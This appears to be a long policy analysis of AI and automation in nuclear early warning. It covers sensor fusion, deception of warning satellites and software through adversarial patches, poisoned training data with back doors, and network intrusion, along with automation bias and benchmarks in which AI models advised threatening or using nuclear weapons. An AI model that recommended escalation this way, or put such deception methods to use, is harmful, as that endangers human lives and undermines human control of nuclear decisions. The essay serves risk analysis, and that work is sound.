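China is the main case in the public debate over whether fusion will weaken dual phenomenology, the requirement that two kinds of sensor agree. Richter and Tom think China probably does not have this requirement. In the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* in April 2026, they argued that a command centre must be able to identify the source of its data before it can impose one. Merging the data can make the source harder to trace. They fear that operators under time pressure may rely on a high-confidence fused assessment rather than wait for two separate ones.

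They cite three fusion papers by authors with military affiliations. In one, Xue Guibin and colleagues propose a system to recognise ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Xue's team belongs to units associated with the Korla Missile Test Complex in Xinjiang. The other two, from 2017 and 2018, use a neural-network model to combine a missile's characteristics from several sensors. Li Changxi and Lin Han co-wrote both, so they are better read as one line of research than as two independent signs of Chinese policy.

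Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that their authors worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts. This supports the view that Chinese researchers put speed and sensitivity first. It is much weaker evidence about the rules in a nuclear command centre, because most writing on AI has nothing to do with nuclear warning.

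The fusion papers are weak evidence that China has no rule requiring dual phenomenology. Serakos's paper, from a US Navy laboratory, combines radar and infrared data and adds their scores together, yet the United States uses dual phenomenology for strategic warning. Such research can serve missile defence, which needs fast and accurate tracks. Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion does not necessarily mean China lacks the requirement.

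They name three kinds of evidence that would count against their inference:

- Fused results only advise or support officers, and do not form the basis for nuclear use.
- Separate algorithms assess the data from each type of sensor.
- Chinese leaders or political writers discuss the risk of false alarms more often.

Richter and Tom found few such signs in Chinese journals. But this means little unless China would probably publish them if they existed. Even the United States did not publish its own warning instruction unprompted. The third kind of evidence is the easiest to find in public, and some already exists. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued that higher nuclear readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely. Richter and Tom read this as indirect criticism of China's own posture.

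Not all Chinese experts share the optimism about AI that Richter and Tom describe. A June 2025 Jamestown Foundation article reports significant debate among them about the vulnerabilities of using AI to process early-warning data.

Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China has everything it needs for a "rudimentary" form of launch on warning. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, announcing a talk by Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, warned that launch on warning could shorten decision times and make technical or operational errors more likely and more serious. These judgements support the concern about false alarms, but they don't show whether two kinds of sensor must agree before China launches.

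China might not want to wait for radar to confirm a satellite warning. According to Andrew Erickson (2025), a specialist on the Chinese military, the Pentagon's December 2025 report says that China's satellites can detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds and that an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. China's large radars then corroborate the satellites by detecting missiles thousands of kilometres away. A warhead moving at seven kilometres per second covers 4,000 kilometres in under ten minutes, so if the radar first detects it at that distance from its target, most of an ICBM's 30-minute flight is already over. China therefore has a strong reason to act on the satellites' report alone, or to give it more weight.

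The evidence best supports the conclusion that Chinese military researchers are working on methods that could weaken separate confirmation of a warning. It is unknown whether China's commanders require such confirmation, and the public evidence is too weak to say that they probably don't.

### When fusion is worth the loss of independence

Combining two equally accurate, independent sensors reduces the typical error by about 30 percent. Radar adds the range that a single infrared sensor cannot measure, and a track can continue if one sensor fails. Fusion can also produce a usable track sooner, because neither sensor has to collect enough data alone.

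These benefits depend on the system's design. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) warns that a model dominated by one data stream can become fragile when a sensor develops a fault. Keeping the sensors separate doesn't always reduce accuracy. In image-recognition tests, *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) found that separately trained networks, combined only at the end, outperformed networks trained together. When one kind of input was much worse than the other, using only the better one gave the best results.

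The case for fusion is strongest among sensors of the same kind. Infrared satellites are not fully independent checks on one another, since one fire can mislead several of them, and those in low orbit have to share data anyway. Fusion is also usually worthwhile in theatre warning and missile defence, where speed matters more than avoiding every false track. In strategic warning, once infrared sensors and radar have each detected the missiles, fusion can improve estimates of where they will land.

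Merging sensor tracks is least useful for deciding whether a nuclear attack is happening at all, because a more accurate position is of little use if the missile does not exist. Software can show a government both the merged track and each sensor's separate result.

The choice becomes harder if fighting or a fault disables one kind of sensor. Leaders following a strict two-sensor rule could not confirm an attack, however many missiles were coming. They would have to accept evidence from the remaining sensors or wait for the first explosions.

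## Can the sensors and their software be deceived?

The false alarms described so far were accidents. An adversary could also try to cause one, hide a real attack, or interfere so often that officers stop trusting the system. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or network a false signal that it accepts as real. Blinding means overloading a sensor with light so that it can't detect anything else.

The table sorts the threats by where they enter the warning system.

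| Point of entry | Possible result | Access the attacker needs | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene in the satellite's view | Hidden launch or false detection | Control of objects on the ground or in the air | Tests against ordinary infrared cameras; accidents in operations |
| Sensor | Hidden attack, loss of trust, possibly a false alarm | A strong light source with a clear line to the satellite | Lasers aimed at other satellites; no confirmed attack on a warning satellite |
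| Data link | Hidden attack or loss of trust (jamming); false attack (spoofing) | A radio transmitter in the right place; for spoofing, also a way past encryption | Reports of jamming; spoofing of missile warnings only argued |
| Ground network | False attack, hidden attack or loss of trust | A way into the computers, or an insider | Accidental false data in 1979 and 1980; intrusions in tests of other weapon systems |
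| Training data | Hidden attack or false detection | Influence over the examples or their labels | Laboratory tests on other models; only argued for missile warning |

### The suspected laser of October 1975

On 18 October 1975 an American early-warning satellite over the Indian Ocean detected a flash 1,000 times as bright as the launch of a Soviet long-range missile. Its infrared sensors then blacked out, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US laser mirrors to Moscow* (1984). Some American experts suspected that the Soviet Union had blinded the satellite with a laser.

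NASA's *Astronautics and Aeronautics, 1975* (2023), which summarises press reports from the time, gives a different account, in which heat like that of missile launches set off false alarms on 18 October and again in the following weeks. Satellite photographs confirmed that a broken gas pipeline had caught fire, and breaks elsewhere in the Soviet Union apparently caused the later warnings. In December, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the reports of a laser were wrong but declined to say how the Pentagon knew.

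Pentagon records suggest that the satellite did not cause a national alarm in 1975. The Department of Defense's *Questions Brought up at the Presidential Visit to the National Command Center* (1978), a memo for President Carter, lists seven false alarms at the national command centres since 1960. Only two came from DSP satellites, both in 1976. One followed the launch of an American Polaris missile, and a computer fault caused the other. The 1975 event may have alarmed the satellite's operators, or reporters may have confused a blinded sensor with an attack warning.

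The cause is less certain than the NASA chronology implies. According to The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 2)*, the Pentagon concluded only that gas fires could have blinded the satellite. The Space Review's *Smashing RORSATs* adds that some people who knew about the incidents rejected the official explanation. The reported brightness is also surprising, because even the brightest fire that Li and colleagues studied was only about 30 times as bright as a large rocket's plume. A burst gas pipeline may burn much more fiercely than those fires. The photographs make fire the more likely explanation, but nobody has published the sensor data.

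A blinded sensor's data reveal little about what blinded it. Laser light covers a much narrower range of wavelengths than light from a fire, but a sensor that measures only total brightness in one band can't distinguish them, and once overloaded it can't measure even brightness. The Pentagon therefore needed other evidence, which it had two months of peacetime to collect. In a crisis, NORAD was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, so the same fire could have looked like sabotage before a first strike.

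Early in 1978, American intelligence believed that Soviet lasers on the ground could jam sensors in geosynchronous orbit, according to The Space Review's *Lazy Cat on a mountaintop*. A Pentagon memo that March judged that the lasers could not damage a DSP satellite or blind it permanently. The two judgements are compatible because jamming is temporary. American engineers still modified later DSP sensors to resist lasers. The CIA had also built a telescope to detect laser beams aimed at satellites from the Soviet test range at Sary Shagan. It installed the telescope on a mountain in Iran but lost the site in the Iranian revolution before the telescope was working. American officials who visited a laser at Sary Shagan in 1989 found that its power was fairly low.

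Confirming that a laser beam hit a satellite does not establish its purpose. The United States also aimed lasers at Soviet satellites. The Los Angeles Times article *Despite Thaw, U.S. Continues ‘Hosing’ of Soviet Satellites* reports that Air Force officials said they used the lasers only to measure distance, while other American sources believed the aim was to disrupt the satellites' infrared equipment. Soviet officers could hardly have been sure of the purpose when American sources disagreed about it.

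### How small changes mislead software

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. The change may be too small for a person to notice. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, recalls experiments in which such changes made software mistake school buses for ostriches and a model turtle for a rifle.

Small changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. An attacker who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 5. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.05, because most of the changes would cancel out. Neural networks are more complicated,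 but many respond to small changes in roughly this way.

An attacker who cannot alter the image file has to change the scene itself. *ColorFD* (2026), a paper on satellite and aerial images, notes that changes to individual pixels are hard to preserve under physical conditions. Researchers therefore often use patches, patterns large enough for a camera to record.

Patches work well against ordinary infrared cameras. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes a panel of 24 cells that electronically change their emissivity, which is how strongly a surface radiates heat at a given temperature. The user can switch the pattern to suit the surroundings. The attack succeeded in 95.59 percent of digital trials and in up to 91.55 percent of physical trials in wilderness and urban settings.

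These percentages depend on what counts as success. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) tests reusable patches against software that detects pedestrians. It counts only people the software detected without the patch, and an attack succeeds if the software's confidence then falls below 0.5. A system with a lower threshold would be harder to evade. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) notes that earlier studies used inconsistent tests, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

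Most of these experiments try to hide an object. Faking a missile would be more like a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses which wrong answer the software gives. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports that its method can carry out such attacks and that existing defences failed to stop it.

### Would the same tricks work on a satellite?

These results apply poorly to early-warning satellites. A pedestrian fills many pixels in a nearby camera's image, while a missile's plume may fill only part of one pixel that covers a kilometre of ground. At that scale, all 24 cells of the *AdvDyn* panel would merge into one brightness value. *Enhancing Infrared Small Target Detection Robustness with Bi-Level Adversarial Framework* (2023) describes small infrared targets as dim, shapeless and without texture, which leaves an attacker almost no pattern to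 alter. In the example above, changing ten pixels instead of 10,000 would move the score by only 0.005.

Secrecy is another obstacle. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know how the model works but can usually send it trial images and study its outputs. The near-infrared method needed up to 65 percent fewer trials than earlier methods, but an adversary can't send trial images to a secret warning system. It would have to build a substitute model and hope that the same deception worked on both the substitute and the real system. *AdvDyn* reports that its patterns work on several types of detector, but those detectors look for ordinary objects.

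Warning software also analyzes movement. To imitate a missile's track, an attacker would need a source that climbs and accelerates and is about as bright as a missile's plume. The obvious candidate is another rocket, which would also deceive conventional software, much as the Norwegian rocket misled people in 1995.

Tamburrini argues that nobody can rule out equally strange errors in a neural network used for early warning. He is right, but the camera experiments don't show that an adversary could trigger such an error from the ground. An intruder in the ground network could alter the data directly and would face fewer obstacles.

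### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of a model's training examples or their labels so that the model learns a false rule. Crude poisoning makes the model generally less accurate, which tests may reveal. A back door is harder to find, because the model gives the wrong answer only when an input contains a particular feature. Researchers have planted back doors in image classifiers in the laboratory. Thousands of error-free tests on ordinary tracks would not reveal a back door if none of those tracks contained the feature.

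Poisoning usually requires access to the training archive, the people who label it or the software that simulates attacks. Missile warning software is also vulnerable because adversaries launch many of the missiles it learns from. A country could deliberately make its test flights unlike a real attack, so that a rival's model would learn misleading patterns without anyone breaking into a computer. This would make the country's tests of its own missiles less realistic, and there is no public evidence that any country has tried it. Automated retraining, which the Defense Innovation Unit favours for its new tool, would give people less opportunity to notice poisoned data.

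### Data links and ground computers

Jamming drowns out a satellite's signal with noise. Unnamed intelligence sources told UPI (1988) that the United States had jammed Soviet satellites as they transmitted data about American weapons tests. Spoofing a missile warning is much harder, because the receiving computer has to accept the false message as genuine. The cyclic redundancy check that NORAD added after the 1980 alerts would not prevent spoofing, since anyone who alters a message can calculate a new check value. With cryptographic authentication, the value depends on a secret key, so the attacker would have to steal the key or take over a computer that holds it.

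The ground computers are therefore a more serious concern than the link. An intruder might be able to make them send out false data, as NORAD's did in 1979 and 1980, or delete a true report. But officers could still check the direct sensor data, as they did then, so the intruder would have to corrupt that data too to sustain the deception. That would be easier if both passed through a shared data-fusion system.

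Tamburrini points out that military contractors use commercial hardware and software that hackers can also obtain and study. He expects modernisation to create more points of attack, and cites cybersecurity expert Herbert Lin, who argues that the military should limit its demand for new computer functions. FORGE and the planned intelligence tool both add such functions, so Lin's argument applies to missile warning too.

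No public audit appears to show how difficult it would be to break into the current missile-warning network. The closest official evidence is GAO's 2018 audit of cybersecurity in American weapon systems. It reported that military testers found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017, and that one team took full control of a system within a day. GAO didn't name the systems, so the audit is evidence of widespread weakness but doesn't identify a way into the missile-warning network. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that the AI models it tests were improving faster than before at carrying out cyberattacks without human help.

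### Who would fake an attack?

A state planning a nuclear attack has reason to hide it or delay its detection, but much less reason to fake one, because the victim might retaliate with real weapons. A false attack is therefore more likely to come from a third party, a side effect or an error. The Pentagon's 1978 memo supports this view, listing as causes the Moon, satellites, computer faults, a person's mistake and the American missile launch. But the memo would omit any deception that the United States had failed to recognise.

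Dual phenomenology also makes faking an attack harder than hiding one. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of deceiving each of two independent sensors. To fake an attack, the attacker must deceive both, which has a 1 percent chance of happening. To prevent confirmation of a real attack, the attacker needs to deceive only one. The chance of deceiving at least one is 19 percent, though the other sensor might still report the attack.

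Fear of retaliation might not deter a third party from faking a missile attack to make two nuclear powers fight each other, because the retaliation would fall on the country blamed for the attack. Cold War strategists called a war started this way a catalytic war. Few third parties could deceive both satellites and radars, and they might find it easier to send leaders fabricated video or audio. But better AI tools for cyberattacks could help more of them break into a warning network.

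Nuclear-armed states might also have reasons to cause a false alarm without wanting a war. Repeated false alarms might teach an opponent's officers to ignore warnings, and a single one might reveal how the opponent's forces respond. In a regional war, false tracks could send people into shelters or make defenders waste interceptors. An attacker might consider this safe because theatre warnings don't normally lead to nuclear decisions, but the American theatre and strategic warning systems share satellites and a control station.

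These objections are strongest for theatre warning and for intrusions that the victim can't trace, and weaker for a large fake attack on a nuclear-armed state. A government that faked such an attack would be relying on its opponent to discover the truth before launching, and couldn't ensure that it did.

### Satellites that also serve conventional war

An enemy may attack early-warning satellites for reasons unrelated to nuclear war, since their role in theatre warning and missile defence makes them useful targets in a regional conflict. Governments have wanted to destroy other military satellites for similar reasons. According to *Smashing RORSATs*, a White House panel concluded in November 1976 that the United States urgently needed to be able to destroy a few Soviet satellites, mainly those that located American warships.

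Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe concerns that Russia or China might extend attacks in a conventional war to satellites with both conventional and nuclear roles, and that either country might attack early-warning satellites if it believed nuclear war was imminent. An American commander who lost contact with a satellite would find it hard to tell which was happening.

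The United States has said it might respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons. Its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said it would consider nuclear use only in extreme circumstances, which could include non-nuclear attacks on its "warning and attack assessment capabilities". Tamburrini notes that the review did not limit these attacks to particular kinds of weapon. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, said a cyberattack could qualify if its physical effects were comparable to those of a major conventional attack. A state that blinded a satellite only to get past regional missile defences could therefore give the United States a reason to consider nuclear retaliation.

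Large constellations in low orbit could reduce this danger. Fetter and Sankaran expect them to be much harder to disable than a few satellites in geosynchronous orbit, because the owner can replace those it loses. This would help against weapons that strike one satellite at a time, but less against an intrusion or software fault that affected every satellite at once.

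## How could a false warning lead to nuclear use?

No false warning is known to have led to a nuclear launch. Several safeguards would have to fail one after another, most of them within about 20 minutes, for that to happen.

| Link in the chain | What has to go wrong | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| A false event gets through the filters | Software and operators accept a glint, a fault or test data as missiles | Happened in 1979, 1980 and 1983 |
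| A confident assessment reaches officers | The system rates the event as credible or displays it exactly like a real attack | 99.9 percent certainty at NORAD in 1960; "highest" reliability in the Soviet Union in 1983 |
| Other checks seem to agree or arrive too late | A second sensor makes a related error or cannot see the missiles yet | No known case of infrared and radar reporting the same false attack; radar was too slow to help in 1983 |
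| Leaders believe the warning | Their officers fail to stop it, and an attack seems plausible | No American missile attack conference from 1977 to 1983; Boris Yeltsin may have been consulted in 1995 |
| Leaders order a launch, or forces go on alert | Leaders decide not to wait, or officers take precautions that the other side sees | No launch; American bomber crews started their engines twice in June 1980 |

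Early safeguards against false warnings have failed repeatedly, but no false warning has led to a nuclear launch. A launch needs an order from the top of the chain of command, although forces may be put on alert without one. On 3 June 1980, the duty controller at US Strategic Air Command responded to a false warning by sending crews to their bombers before anyone had consulted the president.

The activity an opponent sees when the first side's bombers start their engines is real, so no filter or second sensor will reject it. The opponent's officers have to work out what it means. They may take precautions of their own, which the first side's sensors would then correctly detect.

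### Automated launch, assessment and advice

Automation can enter this chain in three ways. In automated launch, once someone has switched the system on, a computer can fire nuclear weapons without further human action. In automated assessment, software judges whether an attack is under way, and people decide how to respond. In automated advice, software proposes or ranks responses.

Requiring a human to give the launch order prevents automated launch, but that person could still rely on a false assessment or choose from a list of options that makes waiting look unreasonable. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) sees the main danger as a wrong output that operators have neither the time nor the information to challenge. She thinks this danger is greater with neural networks than with fixed-rule software, because it is hard to find out how a network reached its answer.

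The American projects described earlier mostly automate assessment. The false-track filter checks whether a track is real, and the Defense Innovation Unit's planned tool would give threats a confidence score. Command centres also have software that presents response options, which is a simple form of automated advice.

### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet system Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", is the closest known approach to automated launch. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), someone first had to turn it on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

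In this account a person still makes the last decision. Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter "semiautonomous", although their abstract also gives it as an example of an automated launch system. Former Soviet officials interviewed after the Cold War also disagreed about whether a fully automatic version ever entered service. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but Russia has not published enough about it for outsiders to check how it works now.

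If the account by Schwartz and Horowitz is right, a false report from a satellite could not set Perimeter off, because the system does not act until it detects explosions. Perimeter might make a false alarm less dangerous, since leaders who are sure of retaliation after their deaths have less reason to launch before the warheads land. But a nuclear accident or a terrorist bomb could set the system off by destroying the leadership's communications while it was switched on, and a false missile warning might lead somebody to switch it on.

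Governments may also want automated launch for reasons unrelated to warning, such as making their nuclear threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia threatened NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. All three groups gave some evidence that automation made a nuclear threat more believable or effective, though the results were somewhat inconsistent. The public also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the members of Parliament did not. Answers to an imaginary scenario can't show what a government would do, but they suggest a motive. In 2019 two American scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build its own Dead Hand.

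### Do people follow a machine that is wrong?

Automated assessment is dangerous if officers accept false results. Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject correct output.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to look. In most of these rounds, an adviser recommended an answer after they had given their own, which they could then change. The experimenters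 randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it was fully tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time, and more often in the harder rounds. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

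These figures do not measure automation bias directly, because the advice was often right. The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice, whereas a warning officer should know the job well.

A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants of similar age and education. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. The cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials, versus 9.0 percent for the civilians.

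Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate the risk when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed wrong advice about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would mean that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials they counted is almost exactly the number of easier rounds with an AI adviser, so the count seems to include trials in which people were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer. They acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI.

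The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as well tested. This is sensible if the testing was good, but it also means that crews may trust new warning software more once officials say it has passed its tests, whatever the tests covered. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

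### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Real crews have made such errors with live weapons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, the Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and both of the aircraft's crew died. On 2 April, the system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and its pilot died.

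Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a complicated series of human and machine failures. The automated classification was wrong, the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft failed, and the crews worked in an organisation that routinely relied on the automatic settings. Messmer points out that both shootings happened with humans in the loop.

Friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles, so even a low rate of misclassification could produce many false threats. Both misclassifications indicated weapons that would arrive quickly, which discouraged the crews from taking time to check.

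A crew can also be wrong to overrule its equipment. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement.

### How far does this apply to warning crews?

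The Patriot cases apply most directly to theatre warning and missile defence, where a small crew may have seconds to act and can fire its own weapons. A strategic warning crew can only send a report, which officers at several other command posts then review and a second kind of sensor may contradict. The shootings are therefore good evidence that trained people can accept a false assessment, but not that the rest of the nuclear chain would fail.

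The cadets' results suggest that training helps, and warning crews get much more training for their task than the cadets got for theirs. But the cadets were volunteers from an introductory course, and all they had at stake was a small amount of course credit. They also worked alone, whereas warning officers consult each other.

Two features of the experiment probably made it easier for participants to reject the machine's advice. First, they gave their own answer before they received any advice, so they had a judgement to defend. In a warning centre, the software's report usually comes first. Second, in the rounds that Kahn and colleagues counted, participants could look at the aircraft and see that the advice was wrong. Stanislav Petrov's operators could look at the satellite's picture in 1983, but an officer who receives only a track and a score has nothing comparable to look at.

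The experiment didn't test errors of omission, such as failing to notice a real missile that a filter has removed. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so probably no one has published an experiment with missile-warning crews.

### What a crisis changes

In a crisis, officers expect an attack more than usual, so they are more likely to believe the same warning. They may have less time to assess it, for instance if an opponent's submarines have moved closer. Commanders may also relax procedures that would slow a response. Because a crisis affects every step from warning to launch at once, small changes at each step add up to a larger risk of nuclear use.

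Suppose, using invented numbers, that in peacetime each of the five links has a one in ten chance of failing if the link before it has failed. A false event then gets through all five about once in 100,000. If a crisis raises each chance to three in ten, a false event gets through about once in 400. Tripling each link's chance of failure therefore makes the whole chain about 240 times as likely to fail.

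In a crisis or a war, STRATCOM's instruction SI 534-16 lets site commanders drop the rule that an operator must take two actions to release a theatre missile report. Dropping the rule would cause more accidental reports, but it wouldn't remove a check on mistaken judgement, because the same operator takes both actions. An operator who believes a false track would release the report with or without the rule.

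Other wartime provisions may weaken checks on reports more seriously. According to Hayes, if the Missile Warning Center cannot join the conference call to check a theatre launch, the unit that reported the launch runs the call and summarises the event itself. Under the instruction, units should also expect no reply from some participants during real events, and participants may leave the call for more urgent work. During a large regional attack, a false report might therefore reach forces when fewer people are available to contradict it.

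If a theatre unit's equipment develops a fault and sends false reports, the unit must stop them, by switching off its own transmission systems if necessary. This protects everyone else from false data, but the region loses that unit's warnings until somebody fixes the fault.

### Could a regional error reach the strategic system?

A false regional report would have to get past several barriers to spread into strategic warning through the data alone, as Hayes fears. Regional and strategic warning use separate communications, the Missile Warning Center checks each theatre report, and the unit that sent a false report has to cancel it. NORAD's commander assesses only attacks on North America, and a short-range missile would be predicted to land elsewhere. Radar would also detect no missile. Hayes himself notes that STRATCOM's central position could allow it to overrule a regional error.

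A typing mistake by one operator is unlikely to get through all these checks. A fault in the satellites or the control station is more worrying because both systems use them, so both would receive the false data. This would be a common-cause failure rather than the spread of a regional error.

Errors also sometimes spread through the Cold War networks, which Hayes considers looser. In November 1979, NORAD's computers automatically sent data from a simulated attack to other command posts.

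His concern is stronger if the error spreads through people's actions. In 2011 the US Army had mobile ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan that received satellite data directly. They could pass warnings into Link 16, a data network that connects aircraft, ships and air defences. This gives troops more time to take shelter, but it also means a false report quickly reaches forces that can shoot. If they attacked a suspected launcher, a nuclear-armed opponent would see a real attack. Strategic warning officers on both sides would then have correct data about a real clash and good reason to expect worse, even if no false report had crossed from one system to the other. There is no public record of either kind of spread, but spread through people's actions requires fewer safeguards to fail.

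### Language models as advisers

A language model could summarise a warning for leaders or suggest how to respond. The newest large test of how such models answer nuclear questions is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. In those 76, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in random order.

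Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 percent of the answers to the escalation questions recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 2 percent of its answers. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all its answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions, and for 24 percent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

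Inconsistency in an AI adviser is a practical problem because an official who asks once may not know that the same model would have given different advice a minute later. If the official asks again and gets the same answer, that is still not a second opinion, because both answers come from the same model.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. After a nuclear signal, threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. One model, GPT-5.2, was mostly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much further when the game had a deadline. This matters because a missile warning always comes with a deadline.

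Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne counted games rather than individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If a model had a 2 percent chance of choosing to use nuclear weapons at each decision, about half of the games would include nuclear use. The rest probably comes from the design of Payne's games, which gave models victory conditions, opponents who were also escalating and, in some cases, instructions to play a leader with a reputation for being unpredictable.

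Payne's game also included accidents. The program occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was unintended, just as one side in a real crisis may see the other go on alert without knowing why. Accidents happened in 86 percent of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of them an accident had turned a smaller nuclear move into a full attack.

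Both studies have serious limits. Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which left out options such as asking for more information, and they didn't compare the models' answers with human ones. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial, and newer models have replaced the ones he used. Neither study measured whether a model can tell a false missile warning from a true one. The two studies are evidence against relying on a model's advice in a crisis without testing it first, but they can't show how likely such advice is to cause a war.

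### Predictions and fabricated evidence

Some software is meant to predict an attack before any missile leaves the ground. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports American interest in using AI for "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes to try to stop missiles before launch. A false prediction is harder to disprove than a false launch report because a second sensor has no plume or trajectory to check. The magazine says one company's system made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate, so about one in five was wrong. The figures do not show how many concerned missiles.

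Deepfakes, which are video or audio fabricated with AI, could also change what leaders expect. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands STRATCOM, warned in August 2026 that adversaries use them to influence decisions, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. A fake video can't make a satellite detect a missile, but it could make leaders more likely to believe a false alarm. If a fabricated speech raised leaders' estimate of the odds of an attack tenfold, their estimate after a false alarm would also be ten times as high as it would have been without the speech.

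No deepfake has been publicly linked to a missile warning, and this kind of deception does not require AI. In 2022 Ukraine used public statements and visible troop movements to draw Russian forces away from where it planned to attack. AI makes convincing fakes easier to make, and officials have less time to check them in a crisis.

### Could better software make restraint easier?

Messmer thinks AI could also reduce the danger, because software that analyses sensor data faster may give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests that AI might help officers reject a false alarm by comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or by looking for unusual sensor readings that indicate a fault. The second method would have helped NORAD if the software had monitored NORAD's computers as well as its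 sensors.

Software that helps officers resolve alarms sooner could greatly reduce the risk that one outlasts the decision time. In the earlier crisis calculation, alarms took an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, and there was about an even chance that at least one alarm over 30 days would last longer than the 12 minutes available for a decision. Halving the average would reduce that chance to about 2 percent. But if officers found the new system's false alarms more convincing and took twice as long to dismiss them, the chance would rise to about 98 percent.

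Software can do less to speed up the confirmation of a real attack. It might save some of the roughly four minutes between the first detection of an ICBM and the initial assessment, but radar cannot detect the missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. A president who insists on radar confirmation would therefore hear of the threat earlier but get the confirmation no sooner.

Commanders may also use faster analysis to act faster. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the 2026 war against Iran, AI gave American commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and helped them strike thousands of targets in a short time. The comparison with nuclear warning is imperfect, because an attacker can use the time saved to hit more targets, while a leader under apparent attack has a deadline set by the missile's flight time, so faster analysis leaves more time to think.

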